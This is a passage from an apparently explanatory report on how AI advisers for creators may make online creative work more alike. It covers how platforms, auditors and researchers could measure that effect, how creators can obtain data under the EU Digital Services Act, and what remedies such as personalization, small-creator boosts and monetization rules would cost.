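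A platform could get stronger evidence by randomly choosing which languages get the adviser. It might give the adviser to Polish and Greek creators but not to Hungarian and Finnish ones. Hungarian bakers mostly watch videos they can understand, so few would copy Polish bakers who have the adviser. If the adviser made videos 0.05 more similar in the languages that had it, and similarity didn't change in the others, the trial would measure the full 0.05.

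The trial is then less precise, because it compares dozens of languages instead of millions of creators. Suppose similarity within a language typically drifts by 0.02 a year for unrelated reasons. With 20 languages in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.006, so an effect of 0.05 would be clear. With three in each group, the standard error is about 0.016, and an effect of 0.02 could not be distinguished from chance.

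*Unbiased Platform-Level Causal Estimation for Search Systems* (2025) reports that randomizing by category or city instead of by individual raised the variance of the estimates by more than 30% in its trials. That would widen the margin of error by about 14%, which a large platform could easily tolerate.

Randomizing by topic would provide more groups than randomizing by language, but ideas move between topics more easily than between languages. A baker who never watches bicycle videos is unlikely to start making videos about brake repair, but may well pick up a style of opening that has spread from bicycle channels to cooking channels. Randomizing by topic is therefore better for detecting convergence in subjects, and randomizing by language for detecting convergence in form.

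A platform can also build the groups from its records of who interacts with whom. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes a method that keeps each creator together with the viewers who respond to their work, so that a change to the recommender reaches all of them or none. One version of the method still had spillover of about 20%, and such methods tend to select an unrepresentative set of creators. To test an adviser, a platform would have to group creators with the other creators they watch. Popular channels would be the hardest to place, because so many creators watch them.

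An experiment could alternate weeks with and without the adviser instead of dividing creators into groups. But *Unbiased Platform-Level Causal Estimation for Search Systems* notes that this design works poorly when effects persist, and a creator who learned a formula one week would still know it the next.

The most informative design would vary by language the share of creators who get the adviser, as the Danish job-search experiment varied its share by region. Some languages would have no advised creators, some half, and some nearly all. Comparing unadvised creators in the half-advised languages with creators in the languages that have no adviser would measure the 0.03 that a holdout misses. The languages where nearly all creators are advised would show what happens when almost everyone acts on the same information.

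### Auditing an adviser from outside

Outsiders can study what an adviser recommends without running a platform experiment. They might recruit the owners of 50 bread channels and 50 bicycle channels. On the same day, each owner would write down nine video ideas of their own, then consult Ask Studio about what to make next and save the nine ideas shown in the Inspiration tab. People who didn't know where the ideas came from would group the ones that were the same.

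Suppose they found the following overlaps.

| Two lists of nine ideas | Ideas in common |
|---|---|
| The adviser's ideas for one bread channel, requested twice | 4 |
| The adviser's ideas for two different bread channels | 3 |
| Two bread creators' own ideas | 1 |
| The adviser's ideas for a bread channel and a bicycle channel | 0 |

The advice would be making bread channels more alike, since its lists overlap three times as much as the creators' own. The first row shows how much the adviser personalizes its lists. If two requests from the same channel share only four ideas, and requests from two different channels share three, the adviser is making little use of what distinguishes the channels. The last row suggests that the bread and bicycle channels would stay separate.

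Nguyen and colleagues similarly ran one AI model 50 times on each creative task and compared its answers with those of 50 people. Asked why stars might be disappearing, people suggested that aliens were draining their energy, or that the world was an illusion and its artist was erasing the stars. The AI repeatedly proposed a drifting mass of dark matter.

An audit should also use the videos creators published, because their own lists show what they say they would make. Auditors could measure how much bread channels overlapped without the Inspiration tab by comparing the last nine videos each channel published before July 2025, when the tab went worldwide. They would have to reduce each video to a one-line idea, because comparing full videos with short suggestions would bring back the problem of length.

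Auditors next need to find out whether creators use the adviser's ideas. Counting the ideas that match later uploads would exaggerate its influence, because a bread channel may have been about to make a sourdough video anyway. To correct for this, auditors could use a browser extension that records all the ideas but hides a random half from each creator, then compare how often the shown and hidden ideas appear in later uploads.

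Suppose the 100 channels received 9,000 ideas over several months, and the extension hid half of them. If 180 of the visible ideas and 90 of the hidden ones became videos, the advice caused about 90 videos. Counting matches alone would credit the advice with all 180. The experiment would also measure the share of suggestions that become published work, which platforms don't disclose.

Auditors can use Jo and Raghavan's method for tracing AI text when the creator talks to a chatbot. They credited a phrase to the AI only if it appeared in the AI's output and the writer had not already typed it in the request. They looked for ten-word matches in the stories but three-word matches in the much shorter pitches, where a small edit could break up a longer match. Video ideas change more than phrases do before publication, so auditors would have to match them by meaning, and they would not know which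 ideas the owner had seen.

This kind of audit is more limited than a market trial, because its volunteers may be unusually curious about AI and it can't detect influence that spreads from one creator to another. But it could show whether creators follow the advice and whether the advice steers them in the same direction.

### Testing whether tastes have changed

To test whether tastes have changed, researchers have to give people a wide choice again. They could recruit panels of viewers in markets with and without the adviser and show everyone the same twelve recipe videos, half plain and half with family stories. They would randomize the order, and they would hide view counts because the Music Lab results suggest that counts affect what people try. If the markets were divided by language, the researchers could record the same narration in each one.

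Both panels would take the test before the launch, in case they already differed, and again a year later. Researchers would then give each panel a varied feed for eight weeks and repeat the test. Suppose viewers without the adviser pick plain recipes 40% of the time in all three tests. The table shows the results that different changes in the advised market would produce.

| What happened in the advised market | Plain recipes picked after a year | Plain recipes picked after eight more weeks of varied viewing |
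|---|---|---|
| Tastes did not change, but the choice narrowed | 40% | 40% |
| Viewers misjudged their own tastes | 25% | 40% |
| Tastes changed and stayed changed | 25% | 25% |
| Tastes changed, then changed back | 25% | 40% |

The second and fourth rows are identical, so picks alone can't separate them. Ratings could help if panel members predicted how much they would enjoy each video, then rated it after watching. People who had misjudged their tastes would enjoy their first plain recipe more than they expected. People whose tastes had really changed would enjoy it as little as they predicted, and their ratings would rise only over the following weeks.

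Such a test would need about 1,500 people in each group to detect a fall from 40% to 35% reliably, and more if whole markets differed. That is small compared with the experiments platforms already run. Someone also has to test the panels before the adviser launches, which is harder because it requires knowing the launch date in advance.

### What outsiders can obtain

Google's *Researcher Engagement* page lists the YouTube data available to researchers, including titles, descriptions, upload dates, views, likes and comments. Democracy Reporting International (2025) notes that YouTube also lets researchers in Google's program scrape public data, while LinkedIn says little about how to get access. With the YouTube data, a researcher could see whether the titles of bread videos had become more alike, but not which channels had used the Inspiration tab, what it had suggested, or which suggestions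 the owners had opened.

Researchers may be able to get the missing information through the European Union's Digital Services Act. Article 40 gives them two ways to request data from services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains both. Researchers can apply directly to a platform for public data under Article 40(12), or ask a national regulator to vet them and request the platform's private data under Article 40(4). Coimisiún na Meán handles requests about platforms based in Ireland.

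The rules don't exclude tools for creators. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) includes the results of tests that platforms run on new features before launch among its examples of data researchers may request. A platform's internal trial of an adviser would fit that description. Under the regulation, platforms' published data catalogues need not be complete, and researchers can request data that the catalogues don't list. Commercial interests don't automatically justify refusing a request, though they may lead the regulator to impose stricter conditions on access.

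The main obstacle is that the research must concern the systemic risks listed in Article 34(1) of the law, which include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children (European Commission, 2025). A study of bread videos that all open the same way would not obviously qualify. A researcher would have a better case for studying the draft feedback that YouTube offers newsrooms, because the listed rights include freedom of expression and media pluralism. No regulator seems to have said publicly whether creative work becoming more alike counts as such a risk.

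TikTok's *Vetted researcher data access* page groups the data researchers may request under illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, and health and minors, with no heading for creator tools, and Google's YouTube list doesn't mention them either. The regulation asks platforms to include data on the risks they have identified in their annual assessments, so data on a risk that no platform has identified are unlikely to appear in a catalogue. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a free, searchable library of these assessments and their accompanying audits, where researchers can check which risks platforms have identified.

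Researchers also have to specify the data they want without knowing what exists, a problem that *The Great Data Standoff* describes as inherent in the system. An applicant could make this easier by asking for a summary instead of individual records, such as a table of the average similarity between new videos, by week and language, for creators with and without access to the adviser. The table would reveal little about any one person, and the researcher would not have to guess how YouTube stores its logs.

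The private route has barely begun to work. The European Commission reported that regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, most of them for data from social media platforms. Regulators had approved none by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report of a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Weller called the data catalogues superficial and recommended combining Article 40 requests with scraping and user-donated data. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) published an account of their own rejected request, *If at first you don't succeed*, so that later applicants could learn from it.

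Donation is the most practical of these for studying advisers, because creators can see and save the suggestions they receive. It also works for creators who get advice from a general chatbot. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that ChatGPT must meet the law's extra duties by the end of December 2026, but the EU has designated it as a search engine. No one has tested whether a request under the law could reach conversations in which a YouTuber asks ChatGPT for video ideas.

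## Ways to limit the influence, and what they cost

Even before anyone has measured how much AI advisers narrow creative work, platforms and governments could try to keep it varied by changing the advice, the feed, the rules on which work earns money, or the law. Researchers have tested several such changes on real platforms, but they mostly measured uploads and viewing time, so more is known about the drawbacks of these changes than about whether they keep work varied.

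### Fitting the advice to the creator

An adviser that knows more about each creator might give less uniform advice. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025) asked 331 American online workers to write a marketing campaign for a fictional company that sells lab-grown meat. Everyone had an AI assistant, but the researchers randomly varied how much it knew about them. The fully personalized version received summaries of each person's results on personality, reasoning and creativity tests, and of an interview about their experience and way of working.

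The researchers also had AI write 100 campaigns by itself. They scored every campaign on how much it differed from the average one.

| Who wrote the campaigns | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 31.8 | 26.8–36.7 |
| People with a generic assistant | 53.7 | 48.2–59.2 |
| People with a partly personalized assistant | 56.5 | 51.0–62.1 |
| People with a fully personalized assistant | 52.3 | 46.8–57.8 |

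Having a person involved had a large effect on variety, but personalizing the assistant had no clear effect. Nobody wrote without AI, so the experiment can't show whether campaigns written with any of the assistants were as varied as they would have been without one.

Personalization did seem to help among the third of campaigns that another AI model judged best, where the score was 20.5 points higher with full personalization. But personalization also improved quality, so it affected which campaigns reached the top third, and the groups compared within that third were no longer randomly assigned.

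The kind of information an adviser has may matter more than the amount. The assistant in this experiment had information about people's skills and habits, while YouTube's Inspiration tab draws on a channel's past videos and its audience. An adviser told that a baker used to be a chemist might suggest a video few others could make, while one told only that last month's sourdough video did well will probably suggest more sourdough.

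Kelley and colleagues warn that platforms collecting that kind of information could use psychological profiles to manipulate people or discriminate against them. Creators could also go elsewhere for advice. The researchers excluded 65 of their 461 recruits for using an outside tool such as ChatGPT.

An adviser could also use several models or give them different personas. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, this made text written by AI much more varied but had little effect on the variety of text that people wrote from the AI's ideas. Those participants, like the campaign writers, were recruited for short tasks and were not working creators.

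### Advice about what is missing

Some advice on Wikipedia has pointed contributors toward gaps instead of past successes. SuggestBot sends volunteer editors lists of 30 articles that need work, using their earlier edits to guess what will interest them. In late 2022, Houtti, Johnson and colleagues randomly selected some places on these lists and had the software fill each with the most relevant article from a neglected category, such as biographies of women or articles about the global south (*Leveraging Recommender Systems to Reduce Content Gaps on Peer Production Platforms*, 2023).

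Over nearly four months, 281 editors received 39,990 suggestions and acted on 1.5% of them. The rate was also about 1.5% for suggestions in the women's biography and global south groups, and 1.1% for a third group on important topics such as medicine and climate change. None of these rates differed significantly from the rate for ordinary suggestions, although the women's biographies were less closely matched to editors' interests. But only 57 suggestions in the women's biography group led to an edit, so a fall in uptake of about a third can't be ruled out.

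The advice seems to have changed what people worked on. Of the biographies that editors improved after a suggestion, 40.5% were of women, compared with 28.8% and 30.0% in the same months of the two previous years. This compares different years rather than randomly assigned groups, but SuggestBot had also nearly doubled the share of women among the biographies it suggested.

Houtti and colleagues argue that a person's record reflects what they happened to come across as well as what they like. If an editor watches the men's World Cup final and improves the article on each player, the software will suggest more articles about sportsmen, though the editor might have been happy to work on any biography. Similarly, a channel's history may reflect what the adviser suggested last year instead of what its owner would most like to make.

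Wikipedia's editors don't depend on views for income, so they lose little by writing about a neglected subject, but a YouTuber who follows a suggestion to make a video about beekeeping may spend a week on something few people watch. The nearest commercial example is Amazon's review summaries, which seem to have led reviewers to write about things that earlier reviews had left out. Nobody seems to have tested suggesting neglected subjects to creators who earn money from views.

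A platform would also have to avoid sending everyone to the same gap. Knowing what share of creators act on a suggestion would help. If 1.5% did and a topic had room for ten new channels, the adviser could show the idea to about 670 creators instead of a million.

### Extra viewers for small creators

A platform can change which work gets viewers without changing the adviser. If less popular work got more viewers, creators might have less reason to copy hits, and the adviser would have data on more kinds of work.

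Hu, Huang and Zhang analyzed a test of this on a large Asian short-video platform in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*. For two weeks in March 2022, the platform ranked videos by 480,048 randomly chosen small creators higher in its recommendations. A similar group of 480,353 got no boost. Small creators, defined as those with fewer than 1,000 followers, made up about 99% of the platform's creators.

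The boosted creators got about 3.7 times as much exposure as the others, gained nearly four times as many new followers, posted 5.87% more videos, and replied to comments more often. Viewers liked and commented on their videos at about the same rate as on the other group's, so the extra output doesn't seem to have reduced quality. The effect on output is small for so much extra exposure, perhaps because fewer than a fifth of the creators in the experiment posted anything during those two weeks.

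The researchers found that the most-viewed 0.8% of these small creators added the most videos. But those creators already posted about 13 times as many as the rest, so their output rose by only about 3%, compared with about 6% for everyone else.

The extra exposure presumably reduced other creators' exposure. The experiment didn't measure how those creators responded, or whether the boosted creators' work became more or less varied. The boosted creators might have tried something new because they had an audience, as artists did after appearing on Behance's front page, or they might equally have repeated whatever had just brought them followers.

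A separate experiment on the same platform tested how small creators' videos affect viewing time. In December 2022, the platform removed half of these videos from the pool it could recommend to 4.5 million viewers. On average, those viewers spent 0.33% more time watching than 9.1 million viewers who had the full pool.

Hu and colleagues report the opposite for the most active viewers, who account for about 42% of viewing time. They watched only about 0.1% less and saw videos from slightly fewer categories, and the published margins of error suggest the drop in viewing time could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that active viewers responded differently from other viewers than that they watched less or saw less variety.

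The researchers also found that the typical small creator spread their videos across more topics than the typical larger creator. As with the Pixiv illustrators who drew on more franchises, this doesn't show that different people's work was less alike.

### Showing people fewer stars

Seeing less work by famous creators may encourage people to make their own. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues ran an eight-day experiment on a large video platform in January 2021. The platform stopped recommending a randomly chosen 15% of its most popular creators to a tenth of its users, while another tenth got the usual recommendations.

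The researchers analyzed 100,000 users who had both posted and watched at least one video in the previous month. Those who saw fewer stars uploaded 2.71% more videos and spent 1.34% less time watching. Their videos got about as much response as the comparison group's, and the users did not gain more followers.

People may have uploaded more because they watched less and had more time to make videos, or because seeing ordinary creators in their feed made them think they had a chance of being seen too. Zeng and colleagues could not separate these two explanations. The difference matters for advisers because only the second suggests that a feed full of hits discourages people from offering anything else.

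The overall loss of viewing time is also uncertain, because users like those in the sample supplied about 90% of the platform's videos but only about 30% of its viewing time. People who only watch might have cut their viewing by more or less than 1.34%, and they would have added no videos in return.

*User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) describes another test, aimed more directly at variety, in which a recommender gave creators more reason to serve niche audiences. During the three-week trial, the number of topics each user watched rose by 0.71% and the platform's main measure of user satisfaction rose by 1.13%. The paper concludes that many creators had begun making more targeted work, but these figures measure only what people watched. It also notes that three weeks may have been too short for most creators to respond.

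These drawbacks are small, and a platform can offset some of them by changing only part of the feed. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) reports that LinkedIn steered more audience feedback toward creators without making the experience worse for readers. The benefit is uncertain, though. In Lin and colleagues' model, showing people a few random works did not stop creators from converging, so extra exposure may not be enough.

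### Launching an AI tool, or banning AI art

A platform's policy on AI can change how much people create, even if few of them use the tool. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* compares two Chinese sites where artists share their work. The researchers are Runshan Fu, Anindya Ghose and Hongxian Huang, according to NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting*.

On February 22, 2023, Graffiti Kingdom banned AI-generated art. On March 6, Lofter launched a tool that generated profile pictures from written descriptions. The researchers compared artists with people who had joined the same site earlier, at the same point in their membership. For example, they compared an artist whose twentieth month on Lofter came just after the launch with others who had reached their twentieth month before it.

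Artists uploaded less to Lofter and slightly more to Graffiti Kingdom. The estimates in *Platform AI Policies*, the study's online appendix, can be hard to interpret because most artists upload nothing in a typical month. They imply that an artist who would otherwise have uploaded ten works in a month would upload about nine in the first month after Lofter's launch and eight in each of the next two. On Graffiti Kingdom, such an artist would upload about 10.2 in the first month.

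Lofter withdrew its tool after two days and apologized twice, but uploads were still lower six months later. Fu and colleagues therefore attribute the fall to what artists inferred from the launch about the site's priorities, rather than to the tool itself. Artists' posts mentioned the risk of replacement, the low quality of AI images and copyright infringement. The public row may also have contributed to the fall, as may suspicion that Lofter had trained the tool on users' art, which the company denied.

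The two policies came less than two weeks apart, so some artists may have moved from Lofter to Graffiti Kingdom. If so, part of Graffiti Kingdom's gain came from Lofter, and a ban on every site would bring a smaller gain. Artists who also posted on other sites cut back more on Lofter, which fits this explanation.

The study counts uploads but doesn't measure their variety. Popular artists and those who disliked AI reduced their uploads more than others did. If their work was unusually distinctive, an unpopular AI tool could make a catalogue less varied even if nobody followed its suggestions, and withdrawing the tool might not bring those artists back.

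Pixiv, the Japanese art site, offers weaker evidence that restrictions help. Kim and colleagues found that illustrators posted less after an AI image generator appeared. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) reports that the number of new creators recovered after Pixiv tightened its AI rules in May 2023. The study had no comparison site, so the recovery could have had other causes.

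### Rules against mass-produced work

YouTube discourages repetitive work by refusing to pay for it. In July 2025, it renamed its rule on "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content" and clarified that the rule covers mass-produced videos. It said such videos had never been eligible to earn money. Tubefilter reports that YouTube later renamed the rule again, to "Generic or Repetitive Content". According to Tubefilter, a spokesperson said this was not a new policy.

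The latest version, which took effect on July 16, 2026, also denies payment for shock content and for AI personas that discuss sensitive topics, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid*. The videos can stay online, and TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) reports that the changes do not ban AI-generated videos. Music now faces a stricter rule, and Hutchinson's *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (2026) reports that YouTube wants to connect fans with "high-quality music made by humans".

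The rule on repetition seems better suited to stopping one channel from posting near-copies than to stopping many channels from resembling one another. Suppose 100 bread channels each post varied recipes, but every video opens with the finished loaf because an adviser recommended it. No channel is especially repetitive, so a reviewer looking at them one at a time would probably approve them all.

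Strict enforcement also penalizes the wrong people. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports that YouTube terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion total views. People who make their own videos but never show their faces said the crackdown was penalizing them too.

Such mistakes are hard to avoid when most channels follow the rules. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 channels mass-produce videos, and reviewers catch 95% of them but wrongly flag 2% of the rest. They would penalize 190 channels correctly and 196 by mistake. They would probably wrongly flag faceless channels more often than others, since those look more like automated ones. Some of their owners might switch to more conventional videos with a presenter, which would reduce variety.

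### Paying for human work

A platform could pay more for work that AI supplies badly, rather than penalize generic work. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* proposes a way to do this without having to detect AI. In its model, a work earns more when few others serve the same audience. Creators can either make exactly the kind of work they want, at a cost, or get a work free from a generative tool that chooses the subject at random.

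Suppose all creators use the tool, and 10% of viewers want beekeeping videos but only 2.5% of the tool's videos are about beekeeping. Suppose also that revenue per video rises with the square root of the number of viewers per video, and that the platform keeps half. The payoffs below are scaled so that average revenue would be 1 if videos perfectly matched viewers.

| | Without a bonus | With a 0.15 bonus for beekeeping |
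|---|---|---|
| Making a beekeeping video by hand, at a cost of 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Using the tool, which costs nothing | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Nobody makes beekeeping videos by hand without the bonus. The bonus makes making them by hand more profitable than using the tool. It barely helps people who use the tool, because only one in 40 of their videos will be about beekeeping.

This assumes that people can't control what the tool makes, but real creators can ask for a beekeeping video and collect the bonus. If an adviser also told them which topics carried a bonus, many might switch at once and turn the shortage into a glut. The bonus also wouldn't stop videos on different subjects from having the same opening and pacing.

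Some companies already pay people whose work helps train AI. The same paper describes Shutterstock's Contributor Fund, which shares licensing revenue among contributors according to how much each has supplied. Paying by volume gives contributors no reason to make their work distinctive, and it could encourage people to upload AI images in bulk if the platform can't reliably detect them. In Jo and Raghavan's experiment with camera pitches, a bonus for originality restored much of the lost variety. But on a platform, someone would have to judge the originality of millions of works.

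### What the law covers

The main rules on algorithms in Europe and China are about what audiences see. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and the largest platforms to offer an option that isn't based on a profile of the user. The law defines a recommender broadly, as a system that suggests or prioritizes information for users of the service. Creators are users too, so a lawyer could argue that a tool that lists video ideas for them counts, but no regulator or court seems to have decided this.

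If the rules did apply, creators might learn why they got a suggestion and could ask for ideas not based on their history. Neither would necessarily make their work more varied. A baker who turned off personalization might get the same popular ideas as everyone else. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, warning people about the bias did not weaken its effect.

The largest platforms must also assess the risks of their other algorithms, which could include advisers. These assessments only have to cover the same list of risks that limits researchers' requests for data.

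China has put direct pressure on companies to make feeds less narrow. Dou (2025), in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms*, describes a campaign that regulators began in November 2024 against "information cocoons", feeds that keep showing people the kind of thing they already like. By May 2025, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, let users review what they had recently watched and adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu had added an "Explore More" button, and Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and Bilibili had also made changes.

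The reported changes all concern viewers' feeds, not the advice platforms give creators. They could still help creators indirectly, because an unusual video has a better chance of finding an audience if viewers are exploring. But an "Explore More" button can't show people work that nobody has made. An official from China's internet regulator said that some of the new features were ineffective and that feeds still fell short of public expectations.

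### The case for leaving advisers alone

Most of the remedies would make somebody worse off now, for a benefit that nobody has measured. Advice from AI often improves individual works. Readers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment preferred stories by people who had received AI ideas, and personalized assistants improved the marketing campaigns in Kelley and colleagues' experiment. Viewers may also prefer a less varied supply, since they watched slightly more when the platform removed half of small creators' videos. More viewing doesn't prove that people were better off, but a platform needs a good reason to deliberately show them less of what they choose to watch.

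Limits on advisers could hurt weaker creators most. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the AI's ideas mainly helped the less creative writers. An established YouTuber can hire an editor or a strategist, but a beginner may have only a chatbot. Kelley and colleagues write that personalization especially helped people with fewer marketing skills, but the difference between more and less skilled people was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and skilled people with a personalized assistant still produced the best campaigns.

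There is also no agreed level of variety for a platform to aim at, and one kind of variety can rise while another falls. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) describes a Spotify experiment in which more personalized recommendations narrowed the range of what each person listened to but made listeners' choices less alike. Suppose two people each split their time evenly between comedy and true crime, and personalization leads one to hear only comedy and the other only true crime. Each hears less variety, the two no longer have anything in common, and the service as a whole plays the same mix as before. People who disagree about whether that is a problem may disagree about what variety is for, and more data won't settle it.

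Someone would also have to decide which works count as too similar. A government would then be judging art, and a platform would be making these decisions at a scale where mistakes are common, as YouTube's faceless creators have complained. Competition may make such decisions unnecessary if creators whose work resembles everyone else's lose viewers. Kerkhof found that YouTube channels became more distinctive when they could carry more ads, which supports this view.

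Competition is less likely to correct an adviser's influence when one company supplies the advice, chooses which videos people see and decides which ones earn money. Giving outside researchers the data to measure an adviser's effect would interfere less with creators than the other remedies would, and no one would have to decide in advance how much variety is right.
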